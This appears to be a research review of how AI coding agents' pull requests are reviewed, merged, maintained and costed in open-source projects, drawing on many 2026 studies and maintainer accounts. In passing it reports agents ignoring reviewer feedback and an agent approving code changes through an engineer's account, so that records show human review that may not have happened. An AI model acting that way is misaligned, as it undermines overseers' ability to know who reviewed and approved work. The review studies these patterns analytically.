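
Gao and colleagues say that projects merged without explicit review about 80% of the AI-assisted pull requests from people who owned no code, but the figures in their table give 87%. Their 79% figure covers everyone who used an agent, including people who owned code.

They also describe this as the reverse of the human pattern, in which people who own no code get the most feedback. Those people did get the most comments and reviews on average. But even without agents, they were more likely than the top owners to get no feedback at all (23% versus 15%).

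The difference between 2% and 87% is more striking, but it is partly due to Gao and colleagues ignoring comments from whoever opened the pull request. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that with Copilot, a maintainer assigns a task and the agent opens the pull request. The maintainer's reply therefore counts as review. If a developer runs Codex, reads the code carefully and submits it under their own name, that reading doesn't count. The group sizes almost exactly match a split between Copilot and Devin in one group and the other three agents in the second, so the comparison is also between different products.

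People who "own no code" aren't necessarily outsiders. Farrag (2026) notes in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that many agent-written pull requests come from the accounts of developers who often work on the project. Gao and colleagues also didn't link usernames belonging to the same person, so a regular contributor could look like a newcomer.

Their finding that 86.9% of projects had no guidelines on agents also comes from a narrow sample. They drew the 145 projects from those whose documents contained the word "agent" or the name of one of the five tools. The share without guidelines may well be higher among all projects.

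Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review, human or AI, on 61.4% of the pull requests in a subset of the AIDev dataset. Only AI tools reviewed another 23%, and the remaining 16% showed some sign of human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites 61.4% as the share without human review, but that share is 84%.

Even so, the 84% is probably too high, because Duma and colleagues seem to have counted only general discussion comments. Their total of 39,122 exactly matches the number of those comments in AIDev, which stores 28,875 formal reviews, such as approvals, and 19,450 comments on particular lines of code in separate tables. They acknowledge that an approval without a comment would look like no review.

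They also compared agents' pull requests with human ones in the projects for which AIDev has both. People took part in reviewing a similar share of both, 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. But about 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human work. In the remaining projects, only about 10% of agents' pull requests show any human involvement.

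### More review since 2025

AIDev's data end in August 2025, and review has changed since then. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a different dataset to follow 2,860 projects until February 2026. Early in this period, projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests without human review. By February the share was about 12%, slightly below the share for humans' pull requests, which held steady at about 14%.

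How often projects skipped review depended on the type of work. Among projects that merged agents' work without human review, the rate of unreviewed merges was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For human work, the rate ranged only from about 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide what to read according to the risk they see. That is plausible, but skipping review of tests is risky because later changes rely on them to catch mistakes.

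The study also gives figures for who reviewed merged pull requests. They are averages across projects for the whole period, including the early months when review was rare.

| People involved in the review | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who opened it or started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
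| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' work gets more independent review than human work depends on who counts as its author. If the agent is the author, the person who started it is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had independent review, against 48% of human ones. If the agent is only a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the agents' share falls to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. Review by the person who started the agent helps with accountability, because that person can explain what the work was for. But someone who gave the agent a mistaken instruction may not notice the mistake in the result, so review by a second person is still useful.

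More review doesn't necessarily mean more careful review. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Yu and others which found that, over time, individual reviewers approved more of agents' code and commented less. More pull requests could be getting a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, likewise find that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code with fewer human review comments per line. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

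Programmers' accounts suggest why review might become less thorough. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to sort the claims in 3,100 articles and Reddit discussions, then built a theory of causes from them by hand. Many programmers say that they skim because there is so much code, and that they are less careful when code looks neat and conventional. One writes, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it." The theory is based on what programmers believe, and nobody has yet tested it against their behaviour.

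### After submission

Projects merge some pull requests too quickly for anyone to read them after submission. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that projects merged 28.3% of agents' pull requests within a minute. About 98% of these came from Codex. These quick merges had a median of 68 changed lines, against 104 for the rest. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about eight minutes to read 68 lines.

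The developer may have read the code before opening the pull request, but this is harder to believe of someone who submits dozens a day. Li and colleagues mention one developer who submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days. Reading them all at 15 minutes each would have taken almost 14 hours a day.

Agents sometimes don't respond to a reviewer's feedback, which Dao and colleagues call ghosting. They count a pull request as ghosted if the project rejected it after human feedback and no new code arrived within 14 days of that feedback. This happened in 3.8% of 2,364 cases, or about 90 pull requests. The rate was 10% for Codex and about 3% or less for the other agents listed. The definition excludes pull requests that are still open, so it misses some that nobody is working on.

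Li and colleagues point out that some agents couldn't respond to review comments at all, so "ghosting" doesn't always mean that the agent gave up. In those cases, the person who had started the agent was responsible for passing the feedback on or withdrawing the proposal.

More often, the project doesn't respond. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests and found that 228 (38%) closed without any meaningful human response. Some sat untouched for a long time before an automatic process closed them. Ehsani and colleagues call this reviewer abandonment, although in many of these cases no one may ever have started a review.

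### Why projects accept or reject agents' work

Duplicates were the next most common reason for rejection in that sample, at 23%, followed by failed tests or builds at 17%. Reviewers identified an incorrect solution in only 3% of cases. Projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their attempts to make software faster.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 353 rejections in projects with at least 500 stars. The agent had clearly failed in 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% were related to the project's workflow, such as when another change had replaced the proposal, and 33.1% had no visible explanation. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues found no explicit reviewer feedback on 67.9% of 654 rejected pull requests. Among the reasons they could identify,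 distrust of AI-generated code appeared only for agents' work. A low merge rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent writes bad code.

A high merge rate doesn't mean that the agent succeeded alone, either. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. In 7.7% the agent revised its code after feedback, and in another 7.7% a reviewer fixed the code directly. Most, 79.1%, were merged without any visible revision of this kind. Reviewers gave feedback or made changes in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests, but in only one of Codex's 167.

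Who is allowed to merge also matters. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares pull requests by agents and people in five projects where the same maintainers reviewed both. Almost all the agents' work came from Devin. The projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the people's, although another account had commented on or reviewed 89% and 95% of them, respectively. Among pull requests that someone else had approved, the merge rates were nearly equal, at 95% and 96%.

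Most of the gap came from pull requests that nobody else had approved. Projects merged 61% of these when a person had written them, usually because the author merged them, but only 12% when an agent had. An agent with its own account therefore had to wait for somebody's approval. A developer who submits an agent's code under their own name can often merge it themselves, which may help explain why so much AI-assisted work in *On Autopilot?* was merged without feedback.

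### Can another AI do the reviewing?

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that projects no longer have good technical grounds for requiring human review of routine changes, because agents can now do everything code review is meant to do, faster and on a larger scale than people.

The evidence on AI reviewers is mixed. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examines 3,109 pull requests and finds that projects merged 45% of those with only AI reviewers and 68% of those with only human reviewers. Contributors or projects abandoned 35% of the first group and 22% of the second. This doesn't show that human review caused the better results, because people may have chosen to review the more promising pull requests. The AI reviewers in the study, which date from 2025, were also weaker than today's.

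Even the case against human review has an important exception for changes that depend on requirements the agents can't see. Manji asked two engineers at Bashi AI when their reviews had made a difference, and both said it was when they compared a change with something outside it. Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests named existing code elsewhere in the project, and thinks the true share is higher.

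The wrong refund period on the help page was an error of this kind. An AI reviewer might have caught it, but only if somebody had given it access to the finance team's memo.

### What a missing record can mean

When a pull request has no review record, a developer may have checked the code before submitting it, the change may have been too minor to need review, or perhaps nobody read it.

AIDev records each change's size, the files it affects and the type of work, which can help to identify minor changes. In Dao and colleagues' data, 7.1% of the instant merges changed critical configuration files, compared with 18.4% of the others. This is consistent with developers letting simple changes through and holding back risky ones. But a short change can still do serious damage, so size alone doesn't show that skipping review was safe.

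Researchers would need logs from the tool the developer used to find out whether the developer read the code before submitting it. The logs could show whether the developer opened the changed files, how long they stayed open and whether the developer asked for corrections. Public projects don't publish such logs. Even with them, an open file doesn't prove that anyone was paying attention. Interviews or planted errors would test that better.

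Records of tests are also hard to interpret. Dautovi and Wu tried to measure whether pull requests contained evidence that someone had checked the change, and agents' work appeared to score higher than human work. But the method's results matched human judgements in only 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the kind of evidence, and the two raters often disagreed with each other.

A review record can also exist when no person has reviewed anything. From 3 October 2026, Bashi AI required every change to its main code to be approved from an account other than the author's. All 263 changes it merged over the next two weeks met this rule, apart from routine updates by bots. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account.

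GitHub showed these as ordinary approvals by Manji. Manji had made some of the decisions and had an agent pass them on, but had left others to an agent. Nobody recorded which were which. Saved transcripts of the agents' work showed that an agent had sent each approval, but not whether a person had decided to give it. This is one company's account of itself, but any study that counts approvals from human accounts as human review could mistakenly include decisions made by agents.

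Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor would pick a piece of work and have the people responsible explain it without help from AI. A good explanation would show that somebody understands the code now and could help repair it. It wouldn't prove that anyone had reviewed the code before the merge, because the people explaining it might have read it only after hearing about the audit.

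## Who maintains agents' work, and does its quality decline?

After a project merges an agent's change, somebody has to repair, update and adapt that code for as long as the project uses it. Many programmers expect this maintenance to get harder over time if nobody looks after the code as a whole, even if each change seemed fine when it was merged. Researchers have now followed agents' code for long enough to test that expectation.

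### How small changes could add up

*Slop Creep* (Tane, 2026) describes how the quality of agents' work could decline. An agent usually works from a request and the files it reads for it. When asked to add a feature, it may miss that four similar ones already exist and should share their code, or that the database design it is extending was a mistake. The new feature works, passes review and becomes the foundation for the next change. Tane imagines that six months later the project has six ways of doing the same thing, and every new feature requires editing tens of files. Programmers call the extra work that such code creates later "technical debt".

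People make these mistakes too, and Tane admits making most of them while building an earlier product. But they used to take months to cause a crisis, and work slowed as the code got worse, so the team noticed and had to fix the design. An agent can keep adding to badly organised code without slowing down, and Tane's side project with an agent reached a crisis in days.

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* adds that duplication can spread. Agents look for existing code to imitate. If one writes a function that the project already has under another name, and a reviewer lets it through, later agents may copy the duplicate.

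The same thing could happen outside software. Suppose the booking company's agent states the refund period on six help pages instead of linking to a single page. All six are correct, so a reviewer reading any one of them would have no reason to object. When the period changes, somebody corrects the page a customer complained about, and the other five stay out of date.

Tane and GitHub write from experience and offer no measurements. If they are right, agents' code should duplicate more of a project's existing code, and later work on the agents' code should go worse.

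### Do agents duplicate existing code?

There is some evidence that they do. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building agents. They used a language model to turn each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does, so that two functions with the same purpose get similar vectors even if their wording differs. They then scored each pull request P by its closest match:

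MRS(P) = max over f, max over g, of cos(v(f), v(g))

Here f is any function the pull request adds, g is any function the project already had, v gives a function's vector, and the cosine measures how similar two vectors are, with a maximum of 1. Huang and colleagues left out functions that had only been moved or renamed. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

Standard measures would not have shown this. Across 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects, agents and people added about the same number of lines per file, and their code was almost equally complex. Reviewers' comments on agents' work were also slightly more neutral or positive in tone than their comments on people's work.

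But the redundancy result comes from one project, and the gap is mostly in scores from 0.3 to 0.8, where two functions can resemble each other without doing the same job. Huang and colleagues didn't track the code to see whether the duplicates caused problems. GitHub cites the study as showing that agents' code introduces more technical debt per change, which is a stronger claim than the measurements support.

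*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a more direct test but, despite its title, has no results yet. The researchers will have agents redo fixes that developers made before 2021, when the data was unlikely to include AI-written code, and compare the technical debt in both versions over successive releases. Under the plan, each agent will start from the code the developers had at the time, so it is unclear how well the study will capture debt that builds up when agents work on top of their own earlier changes.

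### Who makes the later changes?

Three studies based on the AIDev dataset seem to disagree about who maintains agents' code.

Sawada, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, sampled 508 files that agents had created in 100 projects and counted every later commit (recorded change) to them. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed individual lines that agents' pull requests had added and counted the commits that first changed or deleted any of them. *Who Finishes the Job?* counts only later pull requests that fix a problem the agent's change had introduced. It searched for bug-fix pull requests that touched the same file within 30 days, then used a language model, checked against human judgements, to identify the direct fixes.

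| | Sawada and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | *Who Finishes the Job?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as upkeep | Any later commit to the file | A commit that first changes an agent's line | A pull request that fixes the agent's change |
| Period after the merge or the file's creation | At least six months | At least five months | 30 days |
| Number counted | 1,543 | 2,070 | 263 |
| Made by people | 83.2% | 87.7% | 27.4% |
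| Made by agents | 16.8% | 12.3% | 69.6% by the same agent, 3.0% by others |

The first two results agree closely. People do most of the work on code written by agents. Agents do a larger share of that work than of the work on human-written code, where their share was 7% in Sawada and colleagues' sample and 3% in Rahman and colleagues'.

The third result is less of a contradiction than it looks, because direct fixes are a small part of upkeep. Only 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests needed a direct fix within 30 days. Most later changes add features, reorganise the code or adapt it to something new. Rahman and colleagues also find that when agents change agent-written code, they are nearly always changing their own. Devin, for example, made 85 of the 88 agent changes to Devin's code.

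People appear to have made most of the fixes to Devin's code, as well as most of the other changes. Rahman and colleagues had language models classify the purpose of each change. The models labelled about 14% to 16% of agents' changes as fixes, compared with 23% to 26% of people's. People made 529 of the 617 changes, so by these figures they made about nine in ten of the fixes.

The most likely explanation is timing. *Who Finishes the Job?* covers the first month and faults closely tied to the original change. Devin typically changed its own code 2.8 days after the merge, and in 14 of the 20 cases that Rahman and colleagues read, it was still working on the original task or the next in a series. Someone who spots a fault while a task is fresh can send the same agent back to fix it. A fault that turns up months later is left to whoever is working on the code by then, usually a person.

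The studies also identify agents differently. Codex's commits appear under the developer's own name, so Rahman and colleagues, who count by commit author, will usually credit them to people. *Who Finishes the Job?* can recognise Codex's pull requests by other traces, and almost half of the fixes in its data were to Codex's work. This difference can't be the main reason the studies disagree, though, because Devin uses its own account and people still made 86% of the changes to its code.

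These figures don't record who noticed that a change was needed. When an agent fixes its own code, a person may have found the fault, described it and checked the repair. In that case the person acted as the owner, even though the agent wrote every line.

### Do people change agents' code less often?

The main evidence against the idea that agents' work decays comes from Sawada and colleagues' sample, in which agents' files received about half as many commits as human files in the first month, and the changes were smaller. The gap narrowed from the fourth month. Bug fixes made up 12% of the commits to agents' files and 17% of those to human files, while new features made up 22% and 15% respectively.

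Sawada and colleagues offer three explanations: the code may be stable, developers may avoid it because they find it hard to understand, or nobody may be using it. Only the first is a good sign. In data like these, an incorrect help page that nobody edited for a year would also look stable.

Rahman and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, compared agents' and people's lines within the same projects, using a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive. In its simplest form, the model is

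h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β · agent)

where h(t) is the chance that somebody changes a line at time t if nobody has changed it before, h₀(t) is that chance for human lines in the same project, and "agent" is 1 for an agent's line and 0 for a person's. The result is the hazard ratio, exp(β). If one in 1,000 untouched human lines changes on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that 0.8 in 1,000 agent lines do. Rahman and Shihab found a ratio of 0.83, so agents' code lasted longer.

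Other studies had found that it lasted for less time or about as long. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues therefore went back to the same code and analysed it in 88 ways, each of which a reasonable researcher might have chosen. They separated Devin, to which developers hand over whole tasks, from four agents that people supervise to varying degrees. These are some of the hazard ratios:

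| How the researchers counted | Devin | Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Each block of consecutive lines counts once | 1.56 | 0.83 |
| Each line counts once, including generated and third-party files | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Each line counts once, compared only within the same project | 1.06 | 0.81 |

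Depending on the row, Devin's code lasts for a much longer or much shorter time than human code. Of the ten figures, only Devin's 1.56 and the other agents' 0.72 differ from 1 by more than chance could explain.

Much of the movement comes from a single pull request that added 36,537 lines, or 42% of all Devin's lines in the data. Developers later changed only 5% of the lines it added. Without it, Devin's ratio in the first row rises from 0.90 to 1.42. Including generated files distorts the comparison in the other direction, because software rewrites these files in bulk and nearly all of them were in human pull requests.

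How researchers estimate uncertainty matters even more. One commit often changes hundreds of lines in a project, so those lines are not independent evidence. When Rahman and colleagues treated them as independent, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects showed that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. When they accounted for the connection between lines in the same project, only three analyses showed this, about as many as would be expected by chance.

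The results were much more consistent for the supervised agents. Their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and was replaced sooner in only one, with no clear difference in the other 19. Copilot accounts for most of this advantage, as its lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same projects. Rahman and colleagues can't say whether Copilot's code is better or whether people give it tasks that need less revision later. The result largely held when they allowed for the age and type of the files.

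Individual projects can also differ widely from the averages. In one project, developers changed 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of those written by humans, while in another they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the humans'.

### Does agents' code need more repairs?

How often people fix code is a better sign of its quality than how often they change it. The evidence on fixes is slightly unfavorable to agents.

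*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Agents' lines changed at about the same overall rate as human lines, but fixes changed or removed them at a 46% higher rate. Agents' changes also introduced more security weaknesses. When agents' share of a project's code rose in one month, the rate of fixes, including fixes by people, tended to rise in the next. An accumulation of poor work could explain this, but a project might also use more agents and fix more bugs simply because it is busy.

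*Who Finishes the Job?* found a similar difference with a stricter definition of a fix. Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.3% of people's needed a direct fix within 30 days. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). In absolute terms, the difference is about one extra fix for every 75 merges.

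Rahman and colleagues are more doubtful, because it is hard to tell what counts as a fix. Researchers usually rely on keywords in commit messages. One commit in the data has a message that begins with "fix:" and describes a code style update "to fix failing workflow". The commit was the first to change 128 of Devin's lines, and it mostly reformatted them. The keyword rules counted it as a bug fix, but two of three language models classed it as an improvement to existing code.

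When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the direction of the result depended on how they classified commits. Agents' code received fixes at 0.68 times the human rate when they used keyword rules and 1.37 times when they used language models, but neither figure was statistically significant. After correcting for the language models' errors, they estimated that fixes made up about 24% of the commits that changed code from any of the three groups.

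This weakens Xia and Miller's result but doesn't overturn it. Xia and Miller used better rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and the resulting labels closely matched a person's on 100 commits. In the later study, language models agreed with people far more often than keyword rules did, and the models' result was in the same direction as Xia and Miller's. Agents' code from this period, mostly 2025, therefore probably needed somewhat more repair than human code. Newer agents may do better.

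### Building on an agent's own work

Public records don't let researchers separate the quality of agents' code from the kinds of tasks people give agents. Two experiments solve this problem by having an agent do the same task twice, once building on human-written code and once on agent-written code.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks of real programming problems with tests for the answers. For each task, they deleted the contents of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept the rewrite only if it passed all the existing tests but did not already solve the task. An agent then attempted the task on both the human code and the agent's version.

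The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent worked on agent code. It covers only the tasks that all four models could attempt.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
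| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success rates fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The FeatBench figures are weak evidence because they rest on 16 tasks, so a difference of 12.5 percentage points is only two tasks. Patel and colleagues also ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. But in the 454 cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one on human code 64% of the time. On average, success rates fell by about 4 percentage points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring.

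Standard measures of length and complexity mostly didn't predict when agent code would cause a failure. The clearest signs were small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors. Existing tests often don't cover these details, so a reviewer who relied on the tests would miss them.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested longer sequences. They assembled 100 series of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes in each series, an agent started either from the developers' code at that point or from its own earlier work. They tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 paired attempts.

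All ten combinations did worse when building on their own earlier work, by 5.6 points on average. The gap grew as agents' changes accumulated, from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both attempts started from the same code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

Pan and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, which required the agent to complete the new task and the code to pass all the tests for earlier tasks.

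| Condition of the agent's earlier work | Paired attempts | Met the stricter standard, starting from developers' code | Met it, starting from the agent's own work | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Already failing an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passing all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

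In two-thirds of cases, the agent's earlier work was already failing a test. Agents almost never repaired these failures, which often carried over into the new task. In one series, Claude Code split some input incorrectly in the first task. It succeeded at the second task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty logic and failed.

The disadvantage disappeared where the earlier work had passed all its tests. Pan and colleagues also removed cases in which the agent had already solved the next task by accident, or in which they couldn't check whether it had. In the remaining 619 cases, agents met the stricter standard 2.7 points more often on their own work (confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). They conclude that the debt agents leave to later agents is mainly unrepaired failures, and that the code isn't otherwise harder to work on.

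This qualifies Tane's account, in which every change works and the problems come from how the changes fit together. But three changes may be too few for such problems to appear, and most of the developers' changes in the experiment were small, with a median of 17 lines.

The two experiments don't quite agree, because Patel and colleagues found a loss even though all the agent code they used had passed its tests. Patel and colleagues used older models, and their tests may have missed faults that Pan and colleagues' tests would have caught. The disagreement may also be smaller than it seems, because Pan and colleagues' interval for the 619 cases, on the new task alone, runs from −3.8 to +1.6 points. That is consistent with a loss about the size of several in the first experiment.

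Neither experiment had anyone looking after the code. Pan and colleagues hid the tests from the agents and carried failed changes forward, whereas many projects would have rejected them or sent them back. The 14-point gap therefore arose when nobody was catching the failures, and it should be smaller in a project with good tests and somebody who acts on them. Most help pages and market reports have no such tests, so their errors may be more likely to carry over. Both experiments used agents for the later tasks, so they didn't test whether people find agents' code harder to maintain.

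### Authorship and ownership

Research on human programmers suggests that it matters who looks after code. In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird and colleagues counted how many people had made only a small share of the changes to each component of Microsoft Windows. *Who Finishes the Job?* recounts that components with more of these minor contributors failed more often, and that the number of minor contributors predicted failures better than the code's size or complexity did. Rahman and colleagues note that a later study largely confirmed this for other Microsoft products. In open-source projects the connection was weaker, and measures of ownership added little to other measures.

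Bird and colleagues treated whoever had written most of a component as its owner. This is reasonable for people, because someone who writes most of a component normally knows it well, and colleagues know whom to ask. But if one agent wrote an entire component, the component would look perfectly owned, with one dominant author and no minor contributors, even though there might be nobody who understood it or had to repair it. *Who Finishes the Job?* makes a related point about abandoned code. In human teams, an experienced colleague usually takes over because they learned about the code while its author was still around, but no colleague learns the code this way when an agent writes and fixes its own work.

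None of the studies of agents' code measures ownership, meaning a duty to see that the result is good. Huang, Patel, Pan and their colleagues compare code by whether an agent or a person wrote it. Sawada and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues and *Who Finishes the Job?* also record who made the later changes. In most of these data, a project where a careful engineer answers for everything an agent writes would look the same as one where nobody does. The studies therefore can't show whether missing owners cause agents' work to decline. *Who Finishes the Job?* mentions work by Seo and others which found that developers feel less ownership of code as agents become more autonomous, but that finding is about a feeling rather than a duty and doesn't concern defects.

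Xia and Miller's study comes closest to a test. They compared projects by the share of changes merged without review, and found that each increase of ten percentage points was associated with about 6% more upkeep of agents' code relative to human code. If that held across the whole range, a project that reviewed half its changes would have about a third more of this relative upkeep than one that reviewed them all. Of the characteristics they examined, the share of unreviewed changes had the strongest relationship with upkeep. Weaker testing and more existing technical debt were also associated with more upkeep, but the study couldn't rule out chance for either.

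Skipping review may not cause the extra work, because projects that skip it may also be younger, change faster or give agents riskier tasks. *Who Finishes the Job?* shows that comparing projects can mislead. Across all projects, agents' pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. But within a project, a pull request with ten times as many review comments and decisions had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, presumably because reviewers spend longer on changes that look troublesome.

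## Who pays for low-quality agent work, and what rules have recipients set?

Whoever accepts an agent's work has to maintain it. Rejecting it also takes time, because the recipient first has to judge its quality. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone other than the person who caused it, and *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes et al., 2026) applies this idea to low-quality AI-generated work. One team in the paper's material reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. If each took an hour to read, every reviewer would spend five hours a day on them.

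### A small example

Suppose each good contribution saves a software project ten hours of work, and the project spends an hour judging each one, good or bad. If the project accepts a contribution, the sender gets a reward that is worth 20 hours of effort to them, such as a bounty or a line on a CV. Let q be the chance that the contribution is good, and assume that the project always judges correctly. On average, in hours,

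sender's gain = 20q − time spent producing the contribution

project's gain = 10q − 1

The project therefore benefits only if q is above 10%. One sender might take three hours to write the contribution by hand, while another gives six minutes of attention to an agent that writes it.

| | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's time | 3 hours | 6 minutes |
| Lowest q at which sending pays | 15% | 0.5% |
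| Project's average gain at that q | +30 minutes | −57 minutes |

When people write contributions by hand, any contribution worth the sender's time is also worth the project's time to review. With an agent, work can be worth sending even if it has only a one in 200 chance of being good. A contribution with a 5% chance of being good gains its sender 54 minutes on average but loses the project 30 minutes. Reviewing a hundred of them takes the project 100 hours, and the five or so good ones save it only 50.

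The numbers are invented, but they help compare a recipient's options. The project could try to reduce the reward, but it would have to fall from 20 hours to one before people using an agent stopped sending work with less than a 10% chance of being good. A penalty worth a little over two hours of the sender's time for each rejected contribution would have the same effect. A ban may be a much smaller penalty if senders can open a new account.

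### Four projects that changed their rules

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars and televisions. In 2019 the project began a bug bounty, paying people who reported security flaws, and it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), more than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, so the team had to read more than 20 reports to find one. Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to make things up. He decided against charging people to submit reports, because handling international payments is a burden and a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws.

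In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported that slop was no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports were real again. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes him as mainly crediting better tools, and when someone on social media asked what the project had changed, he replied as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He doesn't claim the improvement as a success for ending the bounty. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and Django, told him they saw the same trend, which curl's decision to end its bounty can't explain.

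The better reports have made curl's team busier. Most are now worth reading, and the team is running out of time to read them. Stenberg wrote on his blog before mid-2026 that more than one report was arriving a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending nearly all his working time on them.

Jazzband, a cooperative that looked after 84 Python projects over ten years, announced in March that it was closing (Jazzband, 2026). Everyone who joined could change the code of its projects directly, and its founder, Jannis Leidel, concluded that this was no longer safe with so much AI-generated spam. According to the announcement, every transfer of a project and every change of permissions also went through Leidel, who had warned publicly in 2021 that the arrangement couldn't last without serious funding. Jazzband was therefore already in trouble, though AI spam may have determined when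 it closed.

Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, began with a milder rule. In 2025 its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, required contributors to disclose their use of AI. He said in SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* that he used to get one bad pull request every six months and now seemed to get one every other week. Disclosure evidently didn't keep bad work away, and in January 2026 Hashimoto, writing as mitchellh, announced a stricter policy in *Updated AI usage policy for contributions*. Outsiders could use AI only on issues the project had already accepted, and he would immediately ban anyone who submitted bad AI-generated work. Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* later added a public list of offenders that other projects can use. The policy exempts the project's own maintainers, many of whom use AI.

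The drawing tool tldraw went further and closed all pull requests from outsiders, whether or not AI had written them. Its founder, Ruiz (2026), says in *Stay away from my trash!* that many of these pull requests looked good and passed the tests, but that the contributors often ignored the project's instructions or never came back to finish the paperwork.

Ruiz traced some of the oddest contributions from outsiders' agents to his own use of AI. When he noticed a bug, he typed a few words and had Claude turn them into a detailed report. Some of the reports described bugs that didn't exist, and outsiders' agents then tried to fix them. Nobody had checked whether the reports made sense. A vague note would once have put people off, but Claude's reports looked like careful research.

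Ruiz's main argument would hold even if every outside contribution were good. In the example, a good contribution saved the project ten hours, but a maintainer with a capable agent might produce the same code in 30 minutes. If reviewing an outsider's version takes an hour, the project loses time. He concludes that the value of outside code is "probably less than zero", although he still wants bug reports and discussion.

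Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, reports that Ruiz reaffirmed the policy five months later. It also describes Flue, an agent-building framework that turns every outside pull request into an issue or discussion and has its own agents write the code. Flue's creator, Fred Schott, admits that this leaves a gap if the few people running the project are away.

### How large is the problem?

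These projects wrote about their experience because it was bad, so they may not be typical. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked for the same pattern in 294 widely used projects with more than two million pull requests and issues. They projected earlier trends into 2025 and compared the forecast with what happened. Projects received more pull requests than before and merged a smaller share of them. The merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% below the forecast.

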